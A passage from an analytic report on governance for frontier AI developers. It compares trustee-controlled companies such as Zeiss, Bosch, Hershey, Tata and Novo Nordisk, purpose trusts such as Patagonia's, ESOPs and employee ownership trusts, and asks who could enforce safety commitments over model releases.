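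Huawei's secrecy is less likely to recur at a developer with large outside investors. Huawei had no outside shareholders to insist on seeing the committee's rules, whereas a company that lists its shares in the United States must disclose who holds its votes. But investors would read those disclosures mainly to protect their own money, and they might be content with an arrangement that gives the staff a share of the profits and no power over the board.

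## Histories of companies held by trustees

Trustees who control companies have responded to crises in very different ways, and outsiders have sometimes stopped them. At Novo Nordisk, trustees replaced most of the board within a month. At Hershey, they tried to sell the company until a state official intervened, and at Tata, they split over who should lead it. Carl Zeiss and Bosch have had less conflict, perhaps because old rules had already settled much of what trustees at the other companies fought about.

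### Carl Zeiss

Ernst Abbe, a physicist and part-owner of the Zeiss optical works in Jena, set up a foundation, the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, in 1889 to promote science. According to the foundation, in 1891 he transferred to it his shares in Zeiss and in the glassmaker Schott, along with those of Roderich Zeiss, the son of Zeiss's founder. The foundation's first deed had only 17 paragraphs. A much fuller statute took effect in 1896 and also served as a constitution for the businesses.

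This constitution gave staff legally enforceable rights, as ABDO's *Zeiss Company History* (2019) describes. The firm could never cut an employee's agreed minimum wage. It paid a yearly supplement that depended on profits and owed severance pay to anyone it laid off. Staff had six days' paid leave a year, and those who joined before the age of 40 qualified for a pension after five years.

The fixed wage limited how far the staff could share the firm's losses. Suppose an employee earned 1,000 marks in wages and a supplement of 100. In a year without profits, Zeiss could save only the 100 marks, about 9% of her pay, before it had to start laying people off. The fixed wage protected Abbe's staff from pay cuts by their employer, but they had less freedom to change the terms than the members of the plywood co-operatives, who could vote themselves a deeper cut to save their jobs.

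Abbe's promises to employees were specific enough for a court to apply. A worker whose wage fell would notice at once and had both a reason and a right to sue. His support for science was also fairly concrete. The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung reports that a supplementary statute of 1900 contained 14 articles on donations to the University of Jena. A duty to develop AI safely is much vaguer. A rule that no model may go on sale before an outside laboratory has tested it would be closer to Abbe's wage guarantee, provided that someone with a reason to complain about a breach also had the right to do so.

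Detailed rules can remain in force after the conditions that justified them have changed. Until 2004, Zeiss and Schott were legally part of the foundation, as Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Structure* explains. In principle, this made each business liable for the other's debts, and neither had its own shares. The 2004 reform turned them into joint-stock companies wholly owned by the foundation. According to Cambridge Network's *125 years of the Carl Zeiss Foundation*, this gave them modern governance and the freedom they needed to operate globally.

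The foundation still may not sell its shares, which ZEISS says the foundation's statutes forbid, and the dividends still pay for science. A frontier developer may have to reorganise several times in a decade, so its founders would need to let someone amend the rules for how a trust operates but not its purpose.

### Bosch

Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, holds about 94% of the capital of the German engineering group Bosch but has no influence on its strategy, according to Bosch (2024). About 93% of the votes belong to a separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, which holds 0.01% of the capital. The founder's descendants have the remaining 7% of the votes. In 2020 they gave nearly all of their 7.4% stake to two non-profit bodies, keeping a 0.001% share that carries their votes, as Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020) announced.

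If Bosch paid out €100 million in dividends, the foundation would receive about €94 million for its charitable work and the partnership about €10,000. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that the foundation transferred its votes to the partnership because a charity does not engage in business. The separation also lets the foundation work for the common good without having to question how the company makes its money.

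The partnership's members include present and former Bosch executives. The supervisory board decides whether to dismiss the chief executive, but the partnership, with 93% of the votes, chooses the shareholders' representatives on that board. At companies of Bosch's size the workforce has half the seats, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has a casting vote. If the partnership's members agree that the management has failed, they can therefore have it replaced, but the foundation that owns nearly all the company cannot make them act.

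This arrangement combines trustee control with managing-director control, because some partners run the business or used to run it. A serving executive who belongs to the partnership helps to choose the people who can dismiss him, and a retired one may be reluctant to abandon a strategy he designed. But the partners are much harder to mislead than a panel of outsiders.

Bosch's structure protects the company first. Bosch states in a press release that the partnership's task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and financial independence. The partnership is sympathetic to managers who want to spend heavily on a project that will take 15 years to pay off. A person harmed by a Bosch product has no special claim on the partnership's attention and has to rely on the courts and regulators, as she would with an investor-owned company.

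### Hershey

The trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company exists to support the Milton Hershey School, which houses and teaches children from low-income families. According to Fortune (2016), its 1909 deed makes the trustees responsible to the school, not to Hershey's shareholders. In 2002 the trust owned 31% of the common shares and controlled 77% of the votes, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. Just Food reported that more than half of the trust's $5.4 billion endowment was in Hershey stock, so a few years of poor chocolate sales could have badly hurt the school.

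That July, the trust announced that it was exploring a sale of its controlling stake to meet its duty to diversify (Education Week, 2002). Former pupils, residents of the town of Hershey, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed the idea almost immediately. The company's employees in the town, about 6,200 people, had no vote in the trust, but Fisher relied heavily on the threat to local jobs when he asked the Dauphin County Orphans' Court, which oversees charitable trusts, to block a sale.

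In *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*, Levy reports that one of Fisher's deputies told the judge that the trustees "have no accountability to the deed of trust for their investment decision". Fox News reported that the trust's lawyer called Fisher's attempt to exercise authority over a charitable trust unprecedented and said it intruded on the trustees' lawful powers. Fisher was also running for governor that autumn, which gave him a reason to put voters in Pennsylvania ahead of shareholders elsewhere.

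The judge issued a temporary injunction and the trust appealed, but in September the trustees voted ten to seven to abandon the sale. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet* reports that Robert Vowler, who headed the trust company, blamed the bids. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion, partly in its own shares, which would have left the trust less diversified than it wanted. A joint bid from Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes was all cash but too low, and it lacked conditions that the trust wanted for the community. Vowler conceded that the attorney general's action was "in the back of people's minds".

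The trust then promised Fisher that it would not sell control without the court's approval. In October, the judge also ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any such plan, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. The trustees kept their 77% of the votes but could no longer sell the company on their own.

In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. If the loss fell evenly on all the common shares, the trust lost about $840 million, or more than $600,000 for each of the school's nearly 1,300 pupils. They also conclude that society as a whole was worse off, because Hershey kept an inferior owner. Share prices alone can't quite establish that. A bidder may offer more for a company because it would run the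 business better or because it expects to close a factory, and in the second case some of the shareholders' gain is a loss to the town.

The trust exists for the school, however, and the school's endowment bore part of the cost of protecting the town. In 2016 Hershey shares still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, a concentration Sitkoff called "needless risk" in an interview with Fortune (2016).

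Fisher protected strangers from a decision that the trustees had the votes to make, which is what many people hope an outside enforcer would do at an AI developer. But the people he protected lived in one town and voted in the state where he was seeking office. A dangerous AI model might harm people in many countries, most of whom could not vote for or against the official responsible for protecting them.

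### Tata

The charities known as Tata Trusts own about 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company of India's largest conglomerate. In October 2016, the board of Tata Sons removed its chairman, Cyrus Mistry, after less than four years in the job. Ratan Tata, who then chaired the trusts, took over as interim chairman. Mistry's family owned roughly 18% of Tata Sons, and the family's firms sued, claiming that the majority had oppressed minority shareholders and that the trustees had interfered in running the company.

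A company tribunal rejected the claim in 2018. An appeal tribunal ordered Mistry's reinstatement the next year, but India's Supreme Court ruled for Tata Sons in March 2021. The trustees, acting together, were able to remove a chairman whose family was the company's largest minority shareholder, though it took more than four years of litigation to confirm his removal.

The unity did not last long after Ratan Tata died in October 2024. Mint's *Tata turmoil* traces the first quarrels to complaints that the trustees on the Tata Sons board were not sharing information with the other trustees. In September 2025 the trusts withdrew one of these board members, Vijay Singh, from the company's board. A month later Singh, Venu Srinivasan and Noel Tata, the new chairman of the trusts, voted against reappointing another trustee, Mehli Mistry, who had been close to Ratan Tata. The trustees had agreed a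 year earlier to all become permanent when their terms ended.

Mehli Mistry took his objections to Maharashtra's Charity Commissioner, who regulates the trusts. Among other things, he argued that state law allows at most a quarter of a trust's trustees to be permanent, and that Srinivasan's appointment broke this limit. According to Mint's *Tata Group's November test*, the trusts replied that only a serving trustee or a beneficiary can bring such a challenge, and that he was neither. If the trusts are right, trustees who vote out a colleague also remove his right to contest it.

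By September 2026 the trustees who had removed Mehli Mistry were divided. The Tata Sons board voted four to one to give its chairman, N Chandrasekaran, a third five-year term, and by the same margin to proceed with a stock market listing that India's central bank requires (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Tata Trusts says board vote to keep Chandrasekaran in the saddle*). Noel Tata cast the only vote against the reappointment, while Srinivasan, the trusts' other nominee on the board, supported it.

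Noel Tata called the reappointment a "legal nullity". He argues that the company's articles require a selection committee and the support of the trusts' nominees. Tata Sons says this procedure does not apply to a reappointment, and has supporting legal opinions from two former Supreme Court judges.

The owner of two-thirds of a company could ordinarily settle such a dispute by replacing the directors. But Hindustan Times' *Noel Tata vs N Chandrasekaran* reports that a charity regulator had barred Sir Ratan Tata Trust, which holds 23.6% of Tata Sons, from convening its trustees while their appointments were in dispute. If that trust cannot decide how to vote its shares, the other trusts have only about 42%.

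The two sides have since accused each other of misconduct. *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Srinivasan asked the Charity Commissioner for an inquiry, partly because, he says, one of the trusts issued a resolution to keep him from voting. Other trustees said that he and Singh had breached their duties by supporting the listing against the trusts' resolutions (Mirza, *Tata Trusts accuse Srinivasan and Singh of undermining board resolutions*, 2026). The two men in turn accused a fellow trustee, Darius Khambata, of influencing appointments to consolidate control (Free Press Journal, *Tata Trusts Rift Deepens*). By 26 November the trusts were challenging the reappointment in the Bombay High Court (Outlook India, *Tata Trusts Move Bombay HC Against Chandrasekaran’s Reappointment, Seek ₹65 Cr*, 2026).

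Trustees who support a listing and trustees who oppose it could both sincerely believe that they are serving the charities. A listing would make the trusts' shares easier to sell and value. The trusts' official position is that it would "destroy" the character of a group that charities mostly own. The trustees have no personal claim on the dividends, but that does not settle which view is right. Trustees of an AI developer would probably disagree at least as much about whether a particular model was safe to release, and they might have only days to decide.

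### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, holding 77% of the votes and about 28% of the capital, Virginia Business reports. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* lists four objectives for the foundation. One is to provide a stable basis for the company and the other businesses in the foundation's portfolio. The other three concern medical research, diabetes hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

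In 2025 Novo Nordisk lost much of its lead in weight-loss drugs to its rival Eli Lilly. In May Novo's chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, suddenly lost his job. He said he had felt strong support from the board until the chair, Helge Lund, called him, and Fortune (2025) attributed the abruptness to the foundation's power. By November Novo's shares had fallen 51% that year, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025).

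The foundation then sought changes to the board. Lund's board offered to add a few directors with new skills and keep some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the board and the foundation had failed to agree and that, because the foundation held a majority of the votes, the board would call a special shareholders' meeting. Lund and six other independent directors did not stand again. On 14 November, the meeting elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. He already chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

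Sørensen gave analysts a commercial reason, saying the old board was "perhaps too slow" to recognise how the American market had changed and to make the managers respond (Fortune, 2025). The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said that the business was moving too fast to wait for the annual meeting in March. Lund told shareholders that the two sides had also disagreed about principles of governance (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

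Other investors could complain but could not win a vote because they had only 23% between them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained in November without giving a reason. It abstained again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March 2026, this time citing shareholder protection (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). The head of the Danish Shareholders' Association told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the foundation and the company should stay separate, and asked for an independent chair within 18 months.

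The objections had some merit. Right after the November meeting, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders counted as independent. Sørensen's two positions also removed much of what Hansmann and Thomsen call managerial distance. He promised to serve for no more than two or three years, after which the foundation would return to keeping the company at arm's length. He also left the board of Novo Holdings, the foundation's investment company, so that he would not chair all three bodies, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board Competency Profile*.

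The company nominated two pharmaceutical veterans for the March meeting, Jan van de Winkel of Genmab and Ramona Sequeira, who had worked at Takeda and Eli Lilly, according to insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας*. By November 2026 the business was recovering. Third-quarter sales of obesity drugs had grown by 22%, and the company now expected its sales for the year to change by between −2% and +2%, having earlier expected a fall of as much as 6%, trend's *Wegovy-Nachfrage treibt Novo Nordisk Gewinn an* reports. But a new Wegovy pill brought in about 5.4 billion kroner of those sales. The pill must have been in development well before Sørensen became chair, so the recovery is weak evidence that changing the board helped.

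Novo Nordisk's trustees showed that trustees can confront a board. They acted quickly, but they did so when the company was losing sales and their foundation's holding had lost half its value. It is unclear whether they would have moved as fast to hold back a profitable drug with uncertain side effects.

### How the five sets of trustees compare

| Company | Controlling trustees' share of capital | Their share of votes | Who could check them |
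|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Zeiss | 100% | 100% | Employees, who could enforce their rights under the 1896 statute |
| Bosch | 0.01% | 93% | Staff representatives, with half the supervisory board |
| Hershey, 2002 | 31% | 77% | The state attorney general and a court |
| Tata Sons | 66% | 66% | The charity regulator and the courts |
| Novo Nordisk | 28% | 77% | Other shareholders, who could object but not outvote them |

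Trustees at Bosch, Hershey and Novo Nordisk largely choose their own successors, whereas Abbe placed his foundation under state government officials. Letting trustees choose their successors helps keep out people who dislike the trust's purpose, but it makes quarrels hard to end. At Tata, three of six trustees were able to drop a colleague, and when those three fell out, no outside body had the job of appointing someone neutral.

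Sørensen and the Bosch partners understood their companies because they had run them. That experience is useful for judging a strategy, but awkward when the strategy was their own. Most of Tata's trustees depended for information on the few who sat on the company's board, and felt they were told too little. The trustees of an AI developer will probably have the same problem unless they can see test results and question the staff who produced them, without going through the chief executive.

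The trustees in these cases do not receive the dividends themselves, but most of the institutions they serve depend on that income. A Hershey trustee who votes to give up profits reduces a school's funding, and a Novo Nordisk Foundation director who does the same reduces funding for medical research. A trust that held votes but no capital would not face this conflict. Bosch's partnership comes closest to that arrangement, although a partner who is also an executive still has a salary and a reputation to protect.

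Outside checks on these trustees let Zeiss's employees protect their pay and Pennsylvania's attorney general protect a town from a company's sale, but none concerned products that might endanger the public. India's charity regulator may have weakened the Tata trusts by stopping one of them from meeting when the trusts most needed their votes. If a regulator or court suspended an AI developer's trustees during a similar dispute, the existing directors would keep deciding which models to release.

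## What trust and company law can bind, and who can enforce it

Pennsylvania's attorney general could take the Hershey trustees to court because they ran a charity. A trust that holds votes in an AI company may not count as a charity. English and American judges traditionally refused to enforce most private trusts set up for a purpose rather than for people, and English law still generally treats them as invalid. Most American states now allow them by statute, but the person who sets one up largely decides who can enforce it.

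### Why a trust needed beneficiaries

A trustee legally owns the trust's property but must use it as directed by the trust's founder, called the settlor. If the trustee ignores those directions, the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue, and in a charitable trust the attorney general or another official acts for the public (Gary, 2025, *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*). A trust with neither beneficiaries nor a charitable purpose had nobody to enforce it, and judges usually treated it as void.

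They also objected that some purposes were so vague that nobody could tell whether the trustee was following them, and that a purpose could last forever, which conflicted with the rule against tying up property indefinitely. The legal meaning of "charitable" was narrower than the everyday one. Gary gives the example of a small gift to each child at a school to buy sweets on the last day of term, which is kind but doesn't meet the legal definition.

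Judges made exceptions for modest personal wishes, such as tending a grave, saying masses or caring for a dog. The trustee of such an "honorary" trust could carry out the wish, but nobody could make her. If she didn't, the settlor's heirs could claim the property.

Crawford argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026) that the rule requiring beneficiaries was always a way to ensure that someone with a legal claim watched the trustee. If she is right, a trust for AI safety can work without beneficiaries, provided someone else has the power, the information and a reason to watch the trustee.

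### Delaware's and Oregon's statutes

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted, lets the settlor of a purpose trust name an enforcer, who can go to court if the trustees neglect the purpose. If the settlor names nobody, a court appoints one. Gary thinks the drafters had graves and benevolent gifts in mind. They suggested a limit of 21 years and let judges take away money that the purpose did not need. A judge used a similar rule for animal trusts to cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog to $2 million. A company's founders would not want a judge to decide that their trust needed only half its shares, or the trust to expire after 21 years. Even the 90-year limit in the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* (2017) may be too short for them.

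Delaware has neither restriction. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 312* extended a group of rules about cemeteries to "other noncharitable purposes". Section 3556 of the state's trust code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, now validates a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment". According to Northern Trust's *Advantages of Delaware Trusts* (2026), amendments in 2025 defined the enforcer and confirmed that receiving money from a purpose trust does not make someone a beneficiary. A safety laboratory funded by grants from such a trust would therefore not gain a beneficiary's right to sue the trust's trustees.

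The founders of Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor with about 200 employees, used Delaware's law in 2018. They had tried a farmers' co-operative, which could not admit distributors, and then an ESOP, which they feared could put financial returns ahead of their environmental mission. Gary reports that their lawyers had to write most of the new trust's rules because Delaware's statute supplied few.

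The next year, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2598* (2019) set out fuller rules. A "stewardship trust" must have a trustee, a committee of at least three people and one or more enforcers, and nobody may hold more than one of these positions. The committee decides how to vote the company's shares, and the trustee normally has to follow its directions. The committee must report to the enforcers at least once a year.

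Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, the committee can remove an enforcer without giving a reason. This default weakens the arrangement, because an enforcer who threatened to sue over an unsafe product could lose her position before she reached court. Founders who want an effective check should let only a court or another independent body remove her.

### The Patagonia Purpose Trust, step by step

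The settlors of this trust were the family of Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia. In September 2022 they gave the trust all the voting shares, which make up 2% of the company's stock. The other 98%, which has no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit, as Chouinard announced in *Earth is now our only shareholder* (2022).

The trust's purpose is to protect Patagonia's values and its mission "to save our home planet". Turning the company into an oil business would plainly violate that purpose, but most decisions are harder to judge. Chouinard admits a tension between growing and limiting environmental damage, and a court could hardly work out from the mission statement how many jackets Patagonia should make. A court would face the same difficulty in deciding whether an AI developer's choices were "responsible".

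The trustees carry out the purpose by voting. They elect the board, as Patagonia (2026) confirms, and must approve changes to the charter, including any change to the company's promise to donate 1% of its sales. They could also remove a chief executive if the board failed to do so, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Patagonia reinvents itself again*.

An independent "Protector" can monitor the trust and enforce its purpose. Suppose Patagonia had $100 million left after investing in its business, and its managers spent half on raises for themselves, calling it reinvestment. Holdfast would lose $50 million and could not vote anyone out, though as a shareholder it might sue. The trustees could replace the board. If they did nothing, the Protector would have to act, but she would need to see the accounts to know anything was wrong.

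Patagonia expected to pay Holdfast about $100 million a year. By the time of its 2025 impact report, it had transferred $180 million in total, according to FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report*. That is well below the projected pace, but weaker profits or legitimate investment could easily explain the gap.

The Chouinards elect and oversee the trust's leaders, so the family decides whether to replace trustees. Barrett (2022) found the family's sacrifice of its dividends more remarkable than its continuing influence. That is a fair judgment of their generosity, but it matters to anyone copying the structure that the founders kept much of their control when they gave up their wealth.

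*Set It in Stone* (2024), a law journal article, describes the purpose trust as a strong form of stakeholder governance. This seems truer of Organically Grown than of Patagonia. A chart in the Oregon Legislature's *Governance Purpose Trust Ownership of Organically Grown Company* shows that representatives of groups such as employees and producers sit on the committee that directs the trustee. Patagonia's customers and staff mostly have to rely on people chosen by the family.

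The last question is who can amend or end a trust. Chouinard did not explain in his announcement how anyone could change his trust's terms. Delaware's default rules let people modify a purpose trust by written consent only if every serving enforcer agrees or does not object. In Oregon, the committee and the enforcers can amend or end a stewardship trust if they all agree. The trust's terms normally determine who gets the shares when it ends. If the shares would go back to the founders, the founders have a financial reason to want the trust to fail.

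### Who can sue

| Arrangement | Who can go to court | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose trust | The enforcer | The trust's stated purpose |
| Charity | The attorney general and sometimes others, such as the settlor | The charitable purpose |
| ESOP | Employees in the plan, its fiduciaries and the US Department of Labor | Duties to protect employees' retirement benefits |
| Employee ownership trust | Employees, as beneficiaries | Duties to the employees |
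| Delaware public benefit corporation | Shareholders above a minimum holding | The duty to balance profit with other interests |

A stranger whom an AI model might harm has none of these rights. She could sue for her own injury under ordinary law, but usually only after the injury had happened.

A purpose trust can come closest to providing protection if the settlor chooses the right enforcer, but Delaware also allows a weak one. The trust's terms can give one person, who could be the settlor's friend, the exclusive right to enforce it. They can also reduce or sometimes remove the trustees' duties, as Business Law Today (2019) explains. Where the terms are silent, someone with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer. A member of the public who shares the general fear of AI would probably not qualify,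 though a safety researcher at the company might have a better argument.

Even a conscientious enforcer may not know to whom she owes her duties. A commentary on JD Supra finds no good answer in the Uniform Trust Code. Delaware treats her as a fiduciary, someone who must act loyally for others, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, but no beneficiary can complain if she neglects the work. An enforcer's own interests can also affect whether she acts. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders with the power to enforce Anthropic's trust would presumably not sue trustees for allowing unsafe but profitable strategies.

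A state attorney general has no shares to protect. Under an Oregon statute that FlawFinder reproduces, a court cannot modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case. OpenAI had to deal with state attorneys general because a nonprofit controlled it. Their weaknesses are that they have limited staff and naturally care about voters in their own state, as in the Hershey case.

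### Has a court enforced a public benefit corporation's mission?

To sue, shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a listed company worth $1 trillion, a 2% holding would be worth $20 billion, so the $2 million minimum would apply. Many investment funds and some employees could meet it.

Winning is much harder, because directors have wide discretion. No court appears to have ordered a public benefit corporation to change a decision because it had neglected its mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) found very little litigation about corporate purpose. The MPower ruling of July 2026 helps directors who give up profit for a mission, but it does little for a shareholder who believes the directors have neglected that mission to make money.

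### How an ESOP can strengthen management

A company's board usually appoints the ESOP's trustee and can replace it. In a private company, the trustee votes the employees' shares in board elections, so the directors usually choose who votes those shares in their own election. Federal tax law gives employees their own vote only on major events, such as a merger, a liquidation or the sale of nearly all the company's assets.

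Suppose managers own 10% of a company and outside investors own 90%. To win a vote, the managers need just over 40 of the investors' 90 percentage points, or about 44% of their votes. If an ESOP buys 30% of the company from those investors and its trustee sides with management, the managers need just over 10 of the remaining 60 points, or about 17%. The managers are then harder to remove, even though the employees now own much more of the company.

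At a listed company, employees in an ESOP can direct the votes of shares credited to their accounts. But an ESOP often buys shares with borrowed money and credits them to employees over several years as it repays the loan. Until then, the trustee decides how to vote those shares, unless the plan's terms specify how.

ERISA, the federal pension law, requires an ESOP trustee to act solely in the interest of the employees in the plan, who can sue if it does not. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court decided that the benefits the trustee must pursue are financial. A trustee who voted to delay an AI model purely for the public's sake could therefore be breaking the law, so the founders of Organically Grown had good reason to worry.

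### The British employee ownership trust

Britain's Finance Act 2014 created a tax relief for owners who sell to an employee ownership trust.

- The business must be a trading company or the parent of a trading group.
- The trust must hold more than half of the ordinary shares and votes, and be entitled to more than half of the profits and of the assets if the company closes.
- The trust must benefit all eligible employees on the same terms, though payments can vary with pay, hours and length of service.
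- Large shareholders and people connected with them must not make up more than two-fifths of the staff.

These conditions originally allowed a founder to sell his company to a trust, pay no capital gains tax, and remain in charge by running the trust himself. The October 2024 budget stopped former owners and people connected with them from controlling the trustees. It also required trustees to be UK residents and to take reasonable steps to avoid paying more than the shares were worth. The seller can now lose the tax relief if the company breaks the main conditions within four tax years after the year of the sale.

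The November 2025 budget then halved the relief. An owner with a gain of £10 million, who would previously have paid no capital gains tax, now pays 24% on half of it, or £1.2 million. This makes a sale to employees less attractive but does not change how the trust governs the company afterwards.

A frontier developer would struggle with the second condition, because it means outside investors could never be entitled to half or more of the profits. Employees can sue if the trustees neglect their interests as beneficiaries, but this may not help those who want safer products, because a profitable release that endangers other people may serve employees' interests very well.

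### How a company can get around its trust

Scholars writing for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) argue that trusts are unusually good at preserving a founder's vision, because the law holds trustees to an altruistic commitment. But trust law binds only the trustees. If they hold a share in a company, they have the rights that the company's charter attaches to that share, and other people may be able to change the charter.

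Facebook set up a purpose trust under Delaware law to fund an independent board that reviews the company's decisions about posts. The trustees could protect the board's money and independence, but they could not vote to replace Facebook's directors.

A trust that does appoint directors can lose control of the board while keeping its share. In the earlier example, trustees chose three of a bakery's five directors. If the other shareholders could enlarge the board to nine and fill the new seats, the trustees would still choose three but would lose their majority.

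Delaware law normally gives a class of shareholders its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights, but a merger can remove those rights without such a vote unless the charter provides for one. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Court of Chancery decided that a similar voting right in a company's charter did not apply when a merger removed the shares' rights. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the state's Supreme Court gave shareholders a vote because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

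A developer may be able to sell its assets without changing its charter. If it sold its models and computers to another company, the trustees would still appoint most of its board, but the board would control the sale proceeds instead of the technology. Licensing a model's weights could have a similar effect while the developer kept its name and staff.

| Route around the trust | Clause that guards against it |
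|---|---|
| Amending the charter | No change to the trust's rights without the trustees' consent |
| Enlarging the board | A right to appoint a majority, whatever the board's size |
| Creating a new class of shares | Trustees' consent to any new shares that can elect directors or veto decisions |
| Merging, or moving to another state | The same consent for changes made by merger or conversion, and equivalent rights in the new company |
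| Selling the main assets | Trustees' consent to sales, exclusive licences and transfers to subsidiaries |

Anthropic's original arrangement shows why the first clause is difficult to negotiate. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe a provision that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust's terms without its trustees, which they call a failsafe for the stockholders. Investors about to risk billions of dollars will understandably want one, but it also lets stockholders remove the trustees' powers when those powers start to cost them money.

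These clauses all work only if the trustees refuse consent. If the company is running out of money and a buyer demands control of the board, the trustees may well consent. The enforcer would then have to persuade a court that the rescue went against the trust's purpose, and the trustees could argue that letting the developer go bankrupt would not have made anyone safer.

### Germany's proposal for permanently bound assets

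Germany's proposed *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, or company with bound assets, would make it much harder for owners to cash out. Members would have votes but no claim on profits or on the company's growth in value. If they had paid in €100,000 and the company was later worth €1 billion, they could recover about €100,000 when they left. They could not vote to remove this restriction.

A group of legal academics published a first draft in 2020. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to introduce the legal form, which requires an act of parliament.

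The proposal would put the restriction in company law, so founders would not need a separate trust that a merger or a new share class could weaken. But it would also prevent the company from raising money by selling ordinary shares, and a frontier developer probably could not borrow enough to make up the difference. Members with no claim on profits might still release a dangerous model because they were ambitious or wrong about the risk, and a restriction on who can take the company's money would not give anyone the right to stop them.

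## How governance differs when the main asset is a trained model

A frontier developer's most valuable asset is a set of model weights. The company can copy them at almost no cost, run them without most of the people who trained them, and let another firm run them too. A company cannot do any of this with a plywood mill or a department store. Votes, board seats and vetoes over large sales can therefore fail to cover some of a developer's most dangerous decisions.

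### Bargaining power and assets

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 paper *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* starts from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. When the contract is silent, the owner of an asset decides how the asset is used, and anyone else who needs it has to bargain with the owner. Hart and John Moore's 1990 paper *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* applies this to employees. An employee whose skills are useful only with a particular machine has a strong reason to please the machine's owner, who can deny her access to it.

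Suppose a researcher could spend a year learning how one model behaves. She would give up $100,000 in pay from another job, and her work would make the model worth $270,000 more. If the developer owns both the model and the computers that run it, she bargains only with the developer, and an even split gives her $135,000. If a cloud company owns the computers and could refuse to run the model, an even split among the three gives her $90,000, so she would do better to take the other job.

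Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that people can also gain power without owning anything. A firm gives them access to something critical, such as its clients or technology, and they become hard to replace by working with it. In *The Governance of the New Enterprise* (2000), they give the example of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. In 1994, American fund managers with about 30% of its shares used their votes to block a generous option package for the chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He and his brother left with several senior executives, started a rival agency, and soon took some of the old firm's most important clients, badly damaging the firm the fund managers partly owned.

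A law firm is vulnerable in the same way. If its partners resign, it keeps its office and a name that clients may no longer trust. If a model developer's staff resign, it keeps its weights, which can go on earning money. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the first half of the year it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. It also spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Much of its spending was therefore on future models, and it could have paused that spending for a while without interrupting sales of its current ones.

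However, copying weakens the owner's position. The theory assumes that an owner can deny others access to the asset. A developer can do this only while nobody else has a usable copy of its weights, so a controller has to know where every copy is.

### What happened to investment-bank partnerships

American investment banks once depended on their partners much as law firms do. The New York Stock Exchange did not let its member firms sell shares to the public until 1970. *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships* (Alan Morrison and William Wilhelm, 2008) argues that bankers in the partnership era learned judgment and how to manage client relationships by working beside senior colleagues. Partners had a reason to teach because they could cash out only by selling their stakes to the next generation, who would pay little for a firm with no skilled successors.

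Computers and financial theory then made more of this skill easy to write down. Banks could turn pricing methods into formulas, hire people who had learned them in a classroom, and process far more trades. They also needed more capital than a group of partners could supply. Merrill Lynch, which served many small investors and could benefit early from computerised record-keeping, went public in 1971. Morgan Stanley followed in 1986 and Goldman Sachs in 1999.

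This order fits Morrison and Wilhelm's explanation, since banks that relied more on personal relationships tended to stay partnerships longer. But the partners also stood to make fortunes by selling, as members of the plywood co-operatives did, so technology may not have been the only reason.

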